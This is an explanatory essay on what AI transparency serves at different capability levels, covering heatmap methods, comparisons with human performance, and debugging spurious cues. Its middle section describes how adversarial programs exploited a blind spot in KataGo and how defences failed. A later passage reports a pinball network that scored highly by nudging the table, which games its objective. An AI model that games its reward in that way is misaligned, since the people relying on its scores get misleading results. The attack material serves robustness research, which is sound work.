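# What AI transparency is for when systems are weaker than, comparable to or stronger than humans

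## The claim that transparency serves three purposes

In artificial intelligence, transparency is the degree to which people can find out how and why a system produces its outputs. Neural networks, the basis of most current systems, offer little of it by default. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, but training then adjusts a huge number of internal weights, and nobody can simply read off what the finished network has learned. Researchers have built many tools to make networks somewhat more transparent, from coloured overlays on photographs to analyses of a network's internal activity. One view, from 2016, is that what people should use these tools for depends on how good the system is.

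Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, gave that answer while introducing a method for explaining image classifiers. (The method produces a heatmap, an image explanation that colours the regions which most influenced the output.) Their introduction describes three stages in the evolution of AI, each with its own use for transparency:

1. The system is significantly weaker than people, and nobody can yet deploy it reliably. Their example is visual question answering, where a system receives a photograph and a question such as what colour the fire hydrant is. Explanations should expose failure modes, so that researchers know where to put their effort. The authors cite a 2016 analysis of how such question-answering models behave and a 2012 study of the errors of object detectors.
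2. The system is on par with people and reliable enough to deploy. The example is image classification, with the proviso that the set of categories is fixed and the training data sufficient. Explanations should give users appropriate trust and confidence. For the example they cite a 2014 blog post in which the researcher Andrej Karpathy competed against a network at labelling photographs.
3. The system is significantly stronger than people, as in chess or Go. Explanations should now serve machine teaching, in which the machine shows a person how to make better decisions. The citation is to a 2015 paper on interactive machine teaching.

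The three-stage claim takes up one paragraph of the paper. The citations illustrate the stages, but the paper does not test the scheme as a whole.

The paper's experiments address parts of this claim but don't fit its stages neatly. Selvaraju and colleagues used heatmaps to diagnose an image classifier's mistakes, and to discover that a network for telling doctors from nurses relied on faces and hairstyles. They were finding failures, but in a kind of system they had classed as comparable to humans. With visual question answering, their example of a weak system, they mostly showed that the model's heatmaps looked sensible. They compared the heatmaps with records of where people look when answering the same questions and found a correlation of 0.136, which is low but above chance. They also studied user trust, again with image classifiers. They did not try to use AI to teach people.

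### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Writers on AI transparency use its main terms inconsistently. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, notes that some authors sharply separate interpretability from explainability while others use the two interchangeably. "Transparency" is also ambiguous, and in policy discussions it often means disclosure. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey about language models, uses it this way, calling a system transparent if its developer discloses the parameters, lets users observe things like content filters and calls to outside tools, and documents the model and its data. The three-stage claim is about understanding why a network gave a particular answer. Disclosure helps, but a company could publish every weight of a network and still nobody, including the company, would know why the network gave that answer.

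*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, uses a much stricter definition, under which a system is transparent if people can understand its mechanisms in detail and use that understanding to predict what it will do. It is more useful to treat transparency as a matter of degree, with this definition near the top of the scale.

Interpretability is the research field that tries to understand what a trained model has learned and how it computes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, contrast it with merely observing a model's outputs, and use "mechanistic interpretability" only for the branch that studies internal mechanisms in relation to behaviour. An explanation is information given to a person about why a system produced a particular output or behaves as it does. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*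 (2025), distinguishes explainability from interpretability by audience, with explainability serving ordinary people and interpretability serving mainly scientists and AI researchers. In the 2016 paragraph, the audience also changes, from researchers to users to learners, along with the system's capability.

Explanations also differ in scope. A heatmap for one photograph explains one output. Other methods synthesise the image that most strongly activates a unit in the network. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that these images describe the model overall and do not explain why it labelled a particular photograph a cat. Similarly, for systems that act, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) separates explanations of an agent's individual actions from accounts of its overall policy. Which kind people need depends on the job. A doctor deciding whether to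 accept one diagnosis needs an explanation of that diagnosis. A researcher who suspects a gender bias has to show a pattern across many photographs, and a Go player gains little from an account of one move unless it applies to other games.

A faithful explanation reports what actually drove the model's output, while others only sound or look convincing. Selvaraju and colleagues saw a tension between faithfulness and readability, because the only completely faithful explanation of a network would be a full description of it, and for a deep network nobody could read it. So they tested for partial faithfulness. They masked patches of an image, recorded how much the classifier's score changed for each patch, and checked whether the heatmap highlighted the patches that mattered. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for an older method called Guided Backpropagation.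 A perfect match would score 1, so even Grad-CAM agreed only loosely with the masking test.

An explanation can fail much worse than that and still look fine. *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023), a talk by the Google DeepMind researcher Been Kim, describes a 2018 finding about heatmap methods in general. Kim's team took a trained image network, scrambled its weights so that its predictions became random, and produced heatmaps for both versions. The two sets were virtually indistinguishable. A heatmap that looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything can't show what the network learned. People will still find it persuasive if it happens to highlight the bird in a photo, so asking viewers whether an explanation makes sense is a poor test of its faithfulness.

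### Michie's criteria

The idea that a machine should teach people what it has learned long predates deep learning. In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed three grades of machine learning, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) set out in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. A learner meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also states what it has learned in symbolic form, such as explicit rules. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the training data.

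The comparison at the end makes this a serious test because it requires the machine's teaching to produce better results than self-study. People learn from examples without help, so an improvement between tests before and after the lesson would prove little about the teaching.

Michie's "strong" does not mean stronger than people, though it is easy to misread that way next to the three-stage claim. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, meets only the weak criterion, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) observes, because it plays superbly but doesn't state what it has learned. Muggleton and colleagues describe Michie's scheme as having two independent axes, predictive accuracy and comprehensibility, whereas the 2016 paragraph uses only capability and bases the purpose of explanation on it. On Michie's view, a system of ordinary skill could be ultra-strong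 if its pupils outdo people who taught themselves.

For thirty years the ultra-strong criterion had no documented test, mainly because nobody could measure comprehension. Muggleton and colleagues borrowed a measure from school reading exercises. A person studies a short logic program and then answers questions about it, and comprehensibility is the average accuracy of the answers. One sample program defines a relation *p* between two people using another relation, *p1*, which holds when one person is the father or mother of another. Given that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, the reader must say whether *p* holds between John and Harry. It does, because *p* means "grandparent", a word the program never uses. In the main trial, participants could not work out a relational concept from examples on their own, but they applied it correctly once they had the definition that a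 learning program had produced. So at least one machine learner has met the criterion, on a small and very well-defined problem.

Teaching can also make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Lun Ai and colleagues (2020) taught people simple two-player games using rules that a machine had learned. Rules within a "cognitive window", the limits of what a person can take in, led to significantly better play than self-study, while rules outside it led to significantly worse play than no help. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) made a similar comparison using explanations from language models, training participants on electrical circuits and testing them on two related domains. The explanations did not yet suffice to teach the strategy, and high scores on automatic measures of explanation quality did not translate into human learning. Researchers who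 claim that transparency helps people learn therefore need to test what people have learned.

### Kim's two overlapping sets

Michie's criteria help determine whether teaching has happened, but they don't identify what there is to teach. The most useful picture of that comes from Kim's 2022 keynote, as reported in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022). It shows two overlapping circles, one for what humans know and one for what machines know. Schut and colleagues, including Kim, label them *H* and *M*. The circles form a shared region (*M* ∩ *H*), a region that only people know (*H* − *M*) and a region that only machines know (*M* − *H*). Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they use "know" loosely, to mean the concepts and distinctions that a person or a network represents internally and can use.

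In the Stanford lecture *Model Interpretability & Editing*, Kim (2023) uses the fact that a dog is fluffy as the example from the human circle. The example from the machine's circle is move 37, which AlphaGo played in one of its games against Lee. A commentator called it a very strange move. It changed the course of the game, and Go players still discuss it. Kim says people can reconstruct afterwards why it worked but can't quite generalise from it.

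Kim compares the difficulty to translating the Korean word *jeong*, an attachment somewhere between liking and love that only grows with time. To explain it properly to a foreigner, a Korean speaker first has to teach them a good deal about Korean culture. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) conclude in *Position* that people need new words, both for machine concepts that people should learn and for human concepts that machines should learn.

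Kim does not map this picture onto the three purposes of 2016, but the mapping is fairly direct.

Researchers who debug a system start from *H*. They already know the right answers and look for something that people know and the system lacks, such as the fact that hairstyle doesn't make someone a nurse. The typical fault is therefore in *H* − *M*, but not every fault is. Kim expects surprising machine behaviour to come from *M* − *H*, from patterns that the network uses but people have no concept for. A researcher who checks only for familiar errors will miss these patterns.

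Trust depends on what the user and the system both understand. A user can judge a system's reasons only by comparing them with something the user already knows. An explanation in terms the user doesn't understand may impress them, but they can't check it.

Teaching succeeds when people learn something from *M* − *H*, the knowledge that the machine has and humans lack. Schut and colleagues tried to teach chess grandmasters in this way, using AlphaZero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor. They say most interpretability research has tried to "shoehorn" *M* into the overlap with *H*, with limited success. If they are right, tools built to explain systems in familiar terms can't be used for teaching unchanged, because they leave out the part worth teaching.

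The picture shows that a system can be far stronger than people at a task while *H* − *M*, the set of things people know and the system doesn't, remains large. For example, a system can beat Lee at Go without having the concept of a fluffy dog. A system that outperforms experts on average may also lack something that every expert knows. That system would still need debugging, although the 2016 scheme would have assigned it to teaching.

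### Splitting the claim in two

The three-stage claim bundles together two claims that could be true or false separately:

1. People can achieve each purpose. Explanations can expose failures, make users' trust appropriate, and teach people something that they would not have learned alone.
2. Relative capability decides which purpose matters. Whether the system is weaker than, level with or stronger than people determines what transparency is for.

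The capability claim is intuitive, but there are several reasons to doubt it. People can learn little from a system that gets most answers wrong, and there is no point in calibrating users' trust in a system nobody should be using. However, the 2016 wording ties capability to whether people can reliably deploy the system, and one doesn't guarantee the other. A system may be worse than an expert and still be dependable enough for some use, or better than experts on average and prone to failures that nobody can predict.

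The purpose of transparency may also depend on who wants it, rather than on how capable the system is. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) lists two likely audiences: developers who want to improve the system and end users who want to know how far to trust it. The same system can have both audiences at once. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, classify the uses of interpretability by who acts on a finding and what the action changes, not by how the system compares with people. They also point out that some failures persist or even worsen as models grow, including hallucination (the fluent production of falsehoods), bias, and vulnerability to inputs designed to fool the model. If so, debugging remains a purpose of transparency however capable systems become. The three-purpose scheme also omits checking work that people can't evaluate directly,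 which becomes pressing only once systems are strong.

None of this refutes a milder version, in which capability shifts the balance between purposes but never reduces them to one. Choosing between the versions requires evidence. For the achievability claim, the evidence on debugging is in the sections on finding a weaker system's failures and on auditing language models. The evidence on trust is in the sections on whether explanations make trust appropriate and on explanations that users can check. The evidence on teaching is in the sections on extracting a stronger system's knowledge and on what people have learned from such systems in practice. The capability claim depends partly on the audits, which look for faults in models far more capable than those of 2016, and partly on the section about checking a stronger system's work. But the claim is meaningless until someone can say whether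 a given system is weaker than, comparable to or stronger than humans, so measurement comes first.

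## Measuring whether a system is weaker than, level with or stronger than people

"Stronger than people" means little until someone says which people, at what task and under what conditions. A fair comparison takes five steps:

1. Fix the task. "Reading chest X-rays" is too vague to score, but "say whether this X-ray shows pneumonia" will do, provided there is an independent way to settle the right answer.
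2. Choose the reference people. They can be novices, ordinary practitioners or the best experts, and a system may beat one group and lose to the next. For a question about trust, the right people are the ones who will use the system. For a question about teaching, they are the ones who hope to learn from it.
3. Give both sides the same information and time. A doctor who has the patient's history and a system that sees only the image are doing different tasks.
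4. Compare the errors as well as the averages, because two parties with the same score can fail on different cases.
5. Repeat the comparison when the model changes.

Developers often leave out the details that readers need to check such a comparison. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, developers who use a human baseline should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the resources they had and any differences between their test and the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another reference point, such as expert judgment. These disclosures don't ensure that a baseline is good, but they help readers judge claims that a model performs at "expert level".

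A Go match from July 2026 shows how much the conditions matter. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo, the strongest Go program, by two games to one. Shin had a two-stone handicap, which is a head start of two stones. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) reports that he had said before the match that nobody can currently beat AI in an even game. The result is therefore compatible with KataGo being much stronger than any human, and the handicap helps estimate how much stronger. Some analysts had thought that a top player might need six stones, but two were enough in this match. Three games are very few, though, and Shin said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

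A system's strength relative to people also depends on how much computing its operator gives it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that a KataGo network playing without search, meaning without looking ahead through possible moves, was comparable to a top-100 European player. They estimated that the same network was much stronger than the best humans when it used 4,096 steps of search per move.

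Human ability is the relevant yardstick for transparency, because the explanations are for people and their use depends on what those people already know. It seems a poor yardstick for intelligence in general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers can play much better.

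### Counting who is right on which cases

Suppose a person and a system each answer the same 100 questions, without seeing each other's answers. The numbers here are invented:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 70 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 15 | 5 |

The person gets 80 right and the system gets 85. If the person simply adopts the system's answer every time, the pair also gets 85. If the person somehow picks the right answer whenever either of them has it, the pair gets 95. The most that the person can add to always following the system is therefore 10 cases, the ones that only the person gets right. (This assumes that the final answer is one of the two original answers. If discussing a case led the person to a third answer, they might rescue some of the last 5 as well.)

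Any result above 85 would be complementary performance, meaning that the person and the system together do better than either does alone. This is hard to achieve because the system is right on 15 of the 25 cases where they disagree. The person therefore has to settle more than 60% of the disagreements correctly for the pair to beat the system alone. The section on trust covers a separate measurement, how often people follow the system when they should.

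A person can add correct answers only in cases that the system gets wrong, so they can't add more than the system has errors. A system that is right on 95 cases out of 100 leaves the person at most 5 to add, and one that is right on 99 leaves at most 1. This limit falls whenever the system becomes more accurate, but the number of cases the person could add may stay the same for a while. For example, if the system is right on 85 cases out of 100 and the person is right on 10 of the other 15, an update that fixes only the 5 cases both got wrong would raise the system to 90 and still leave the person 10 to add.

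Here is the same person beside three invented systems:

| | Weaker system | Roughly level system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | 70 | 78 |
| Only the person right | 35 | 10 | 2 |
| Only the system right | 5 | 15 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| System's total | 50 | 85 | 96 |

Making these tables requires recording the person's and the system's answers case by case, because average scores don't show how often the person is right when the system is wrong. If the person scores 80 out of 100 and the system 85, the person could be right on all 15 cases the system misses or on none of them. If the system is right wherever the person is, a hospital that keeps a doctor in the loop to catch the system's mistakes will catch none.

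The case-by-case record also shows how weak the evidence for a ranking can be. The 70 cases that both got right and the 5 that both got wrong don't help to decide which is better. The other 25 split 15 to 10 in the system's favour. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 42% of the time. The evidence therefore supports calling the middle system roughly level with people, and a developer who announced that it outperforms them would be overclaiming. The table also counts every error equally. If the 10 cases that only the person gets right include the cancers, the person's contribution matters far more than the count suggests.

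### One system, several levels

A system that does many kinds of work is rarely at the same level in all of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives more of the breakdown, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

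These success rates don't compare the agents with people. OpenAI sorted tasks by how long a person would need, but that doesn't show how often a person would succeed. At 25%, the agents are presumably weaker than the engineers who normally write such code. At 79%, they could be weaker or stronger than the researchers who would otherwise watch the training runs, and finding out would require testing people on the same tasks.

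Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than have the help of a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. Yet the agents were failing at more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. A helper that is fast and always available may be worth having even if it often fails, so a preference poll can't replace a test of accuracy.

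The figures also go out of date quickly. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae reports that OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. If researchers learn to delegate only what the agents do well, the success rate goes up even if the agents don't improve, so the tasks have to stay fixed.

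Because a system's abilities are uneven across tasks, the three stages have to apply to a system at a particular task. A researcher at OpenAI might want to know why an agent's serving code keeps failing, which is debugging, and also whether to believe the same model's report that a training run is healthy, which is a question of trust.

### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

Even on a single, well-defined task, a high average can hide a serious weakness. Wang and colleagues showed this with KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights.

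The first adversary beat KataGo, playing without search, by getting it to pass and end the game early while behind on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a hard-coded rule and trained a new adversary. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 steps of search per move, a setting at which they had estimated KataGo to be well above the best humans. With 10 million steps, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

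The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring, a danger that a person would see and avoid. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

People can carry out the attack as well. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned it from the game records and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Shin, a far better player, needed a two-stone head start himself to win a match by ordinary means. Both results measure KataGo's strength, but Shin's measures how well it plays normal Go, while the co-author's measures how badly it can fail.

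Fixing the weakness has proved hard. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions that contained the ring attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after some retraining it won 47% of games at 4,096 steps. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- More training on such positions. KataGo's May 2024 network, after well over a year of this, still lost 56% of games to a retrained adversary, even with 65,536 steps of search. Another adversary beat a slightly older network with a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.
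- An arms race. The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training the defender, for nine rounds. The final defender handled all the earlier attackers, but a fresh one, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, beat it in 81% of games at 512 steps. At 4,096 steps that attacker won only 4%, so the defence did help. A different attacker, the last from the arms race itself, still won 42% at 65,536 steps.
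- A different kind of network. They replaced KataGo's image-style network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was to blame. The new program reached top human level and lost 78% of games to a retrained adversary.

Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring. People see these variations as nearly the same and find them about equally easy to stop, but the programs did not generalise from one to the next. The danger of a surrounded ring falls inside the human circle and outside the machine's in Kim's diagram, even though the machine is otherwise far stronger at the game.

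Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Ordinary games hardly ever produce the positions that expose them. Because the four-cell table describes only the cases that went into it, a sample of normal games would put almost nothing in the cell for "only the person right", while an opponent who chooses the positions can produce such cases repeatedly. Anyone measuring a system that might face such an opponent needs to search for failures deliberately, as well as sample typical cases.

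So KataGo needs debugging, even though the 2016 scheme would use it for teaching. Wang and colleagues began that debugging by looking inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring. The internal activity was similar up to layer 25, then diverged sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Training against the attack changed those same channels. They did not fully explain the fault, but they used transparency to expose it in a system well above human level. The paper acknowledges that Go programs may be unusually fragile, so the case doesn't establish that every superhuman system has a flaw this serious.

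### Is capability the right variable?

Comparing a system's capability with people's won't show what transparency is for if that depends on who wants it and not on capability. The 2016 paragraph covers researchers, users and learners, but it leaves out the people the system helps make decisions about.

European law gives this last group a right to an explanation. Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, a person can demand one from whoever used a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person similarly strongly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They are entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure, and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers all but one category on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes uses in employment,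 education, law enforcement and migration. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the right also covers decisions in which a human took part, unlike the older EU rule on solely automated decisions.

The Act was amended in July 2026. The amended text, in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Act generally applies, and sets no later date for Article 86, the right to an explanation. But the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk, and the duties of the companies that build them, now apply only from 2 December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) calls this postponement perhaps the amendment's most impactful change. Lawmakers blamed delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The right to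 an explanation is therefore formally in force, but it depends on a system being high-risk, so it is unclear how much people can use it before the end of 2027.

Article 86 applies regardless of how good the system is. A job applicant whom an employer turned down partly because of a system's score wants to know what counted against them, perhaps because the employer had the wrong exam results on file. They aren't deciding whether to rely on the system or trying to learn how to screen applicants. Even if the system were better than every human recruiter, they would still want to know, and the employer would still have to tell them.

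Defenders of the three-stage claim can grant that audiences want different things from an explanation and reply that capability limits what each audience can get. In the table of three systems, developers of the weaker system have 50 errors to find, a user can rescue up to 35 cases, and the system could teach the person to get only 5 more right. With the stronger system, developers have 4 errors to find, a user can rescue up to 2 cases, and the system could teach the person to get 18 more right. The opportunities for debugging and overriding the system shrink and the opportunities for teaching grow, which is roughly the order Selvaraju and colleagues proposed.

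This reply supports only a moderate version of the claim. None of the numbers reaches zero, so all three purposes exist at every level, and the Go attacks show that a system that makes few errors on typical cases can still have a disastrous fault. The reply also barely applies to the rejected applicant, whose claim to an explanation doesn't depend on how many errors the system makes. Capability might still affect how hard that explanation is to give, because a very strong system may rely on patterns for which neither the applicant nor the employer has a concept.

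## Finding the failures of a weaker system

A system that gets half its answers wrong gives its developers plenty of failures to study, but a list of wrong answers doesn't show what causes them. One common cause is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the world. If every wolf in the training photographs stands on snow, a network can score well by detecting snow. Looking for such a cue takes six steps:

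1. Collect the errors, with the right answer beside each.
2. Explain them, for example with one heatmap for the answer the system gave and another for the right answer.
3. Form a hypothesis about a spurious cue.
4. Test it by changing the input (cut the cue out, or paste it in where it doesn't belong) or by changing the training data.
5. Retrain the system on data in which the cue no longer predicts the answer.
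6. Measure the new version on balanced data, in which the cue is equally common in every class.

Developers who skip the last step can wrongly conclude that their model works. They usually test it on a held-back part of their own data, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that this part often contains the same cue, so a model that relies on the cue keeps its high average accuracy until it is used in the real world.

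Not every error can be traced to a misleading cue. Selvaraju and colleagues listed photographs that a standard network, VGG-16, had misclassified, and made heatmaps for both the wrong and the right class. The network classified one photograph as "sandbar" when the official label was "volcano". The sandbar heatmap covered the foreground and the volcano heatmap covered the volcano. The photograph arguably showed both, so this error didn't reveal a fault in the network that needed repair.

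### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Each layer produces many feature maps, small grids of numbers that record how strongly some pattern is present at each place in the image. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because its maps respond to meaningful things, such as parts of objects, and still show where those things are.

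The user picks a class, say "nurse". Let *y* be the network's raw score for that class and *Aₖ*(*i*, *j*) the value of feature map *k* at position (*i*, *j*). The gradient ∂*y*/∂*Aₖ*(*i*, *j*) is the rate at which the nurse score would change if that value increased slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all *Z* positions to get one weight per map:

*αₖ* = (1/*Z*) × Σ ∂*y*/∂*Aₖ*(*i*, *j*), summing over all positions

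It then adds up the maps, multiplied by their weights, and replaces negative totals with zero:

*L*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σ *αₖ* × *Aₖ*(*i*, *j*)), summing over all maps

In an invented example with two maps of four squares each, the gradients for map 1 are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.5. Those for map 2 are −0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.2, which average −0.2. Activity in map 1 therefore counts towards "nurse", and activity in map 2 counts against it.

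| Square | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 1 | 5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |

The heatmap is brightest at the top left. If the nurse's head is there, the developer has a clue that the model may be relying on the head. Running the same calculation for "doctor" would give different gradients and so a different heatmap.

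Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative totals because the regions that have them probably belong to other classes. Keeping the negative totals raised the method's error rate at locating objects from about 60% to 75%.

The formulas also show what Grad-CAM leaves out. For VGG-16 the grid has only 14 by 14 squares, so thin objects such as bicycles can vanish. Giving each map a single weight discards information about where in the image that map mattered most. Grad-CAM also doesn't identify which property of a highlighted area mattered, so a bright patch over someone's head could reflect the length of their hair, the shape of their face or their age.

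To show finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the heatmap by the output of Guided Backpropagation, which traces fine lines in the image. They called the combination Guided Grad-CAM and used it for the volcano photograph.

### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues carried out nearly the whole procedure on one small classifier. They took a VGG-16 model already trained to recognise general images and trained it further to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 images for each word from a popular search engine. It did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set.

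The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The network was misclassifying several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. The researchers then counted the men and women in the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. A rule that labeled every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right for 85.5% of those images.

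To fix this, they added female doctors and male nurses to the training images while keeping the number of images per class the same. The retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set, and its heatmaps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and the short sleeves of nurses' uniforms.

The improvement is good evidence that the imbalance had done harm, but the experiment has gaps. Selvaraju and colleagues don't make clear whether the 82% and the 90% come from the same test set. The new photographs may also have helped in other ways, for example by showing uniforms more clearly. Swapping in the same number of photographs without changing the gender balance would have tested this. The researchers also didn't edit the input, say by covering faces, to see whether the answers changed.

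Would a simple breakdown of errors by gender have done the job? It would have shown that the network did worse on female doctors and male nurses, and by how much, which no heatmap can. It is also cheap, since the researchers had to sort the photographs by gender anyway to rebalance them. But the heatmaps did add a few things:

- They suggested gender to someone who hadn't thought of it. A breakdown needs a category to break down by, and a developer could just as well have tried age, lighting or camera angle.
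- They narrowed down the cue. If male and female staff wore different uniforms, a network that read only the uniforms could make the same pattern of errors. The breakdown couldn't separate that case from one in which the network relied on faces.
- They exposed right answers with bad reasons. In one photograph both versions correctly answered "nurse", but the original relied on the face and the retrained one on the sleeves. An error count treats these as equal.

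The heatmaps were mainly useful for suggesting a hypothesis, which the count of men and women then supported. Nobody tested whether a second team could have reached the same hypothesis from the error breakdown alone, so the case doesn't show that the heatmaps were necessary.

### Wolves and horses

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) is the best-known study of people using explanations to find a fault. It introduced LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a much simpler model to the classifier's behaviour on slight variations of the input. To test LIME, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

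They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier labeled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same photographs with explanations that marked the decisive regions, and answered the questions again.

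| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, though the study was small and set up to favour the explanations. The only cue was easy to see, and nearly half the students had already guessed it. There was no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. The students also never judged a sound classifier, so the result can't show whether explanations would have made them distrust that too.

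Ribeiro and colleagues also had crowd workers with no training in machine learning repair a classifier that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones. It scored 94.0% on its own test set but 57.3% on websites about the same subjects, because it relied on things like authors' names. A version that the researchers had cleaned up by hand scored lower on the original test (88.6%) and higher on the websites (69.0%), so a developer who went by test accuracy would have chosen the worse classifier. The workers read explanations of the original classifier and marked words it shouldn't use. After three rounds, which took about eleven minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the websites, which the workers had never seen.

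The researchers in those studies knew about the problem beforehand. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) described a problem that a whole field had missed. The researchers compared a neural network with an older design, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that had been used as a benchmark for years. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 81.60% and 80.45% respectively.

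The neural network's heatmaps covered the horse and rider, while the older classifier's covered the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the change barely affected the neural network. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older classifier classified the picture as a horse.

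These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps because they change only the suspected cue and show its effect directly. But the researchers probably wouldn't have thought to try them if the heatmaps hadn't drawn their attention to the corner.

The same team found a way to search a whole dataset rather than look at heatmaps one by one. They shrank the heatmaps to a common size, had a program group similar ones, and then inspected the groups. The older classifier's heatmaps for horses fell into four groups, which highlighted different things: a horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright photographs, and the tag in wide photographs. The method also showed that the neural network, which had seemed sound, recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that the developers' software added to make photographs square. The researchers had missed this when they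 inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a network that outscored people at Atari pinball, and its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. The network was nudging the table so that the ball kept rolling over a scoring switch. On most real machines, such nudging would end the game.

### Testing heatmaps on known faults

Success stories can't show how often heatmaps miss a cue, or how often they highlight something the model ignores. To measure that, a researcher has to know the right answer in advance. Julius Adebayo and several co-authors therefore spent years building image models with known defects. (The next section covers the same approach with language models.)

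In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) began with the scrambled-weights experiment that Kim described in her talk, randomising the weights layer by layer from the output end. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them, though these networks performed no better than chance on new images. A useful heatmap should change in both cases.

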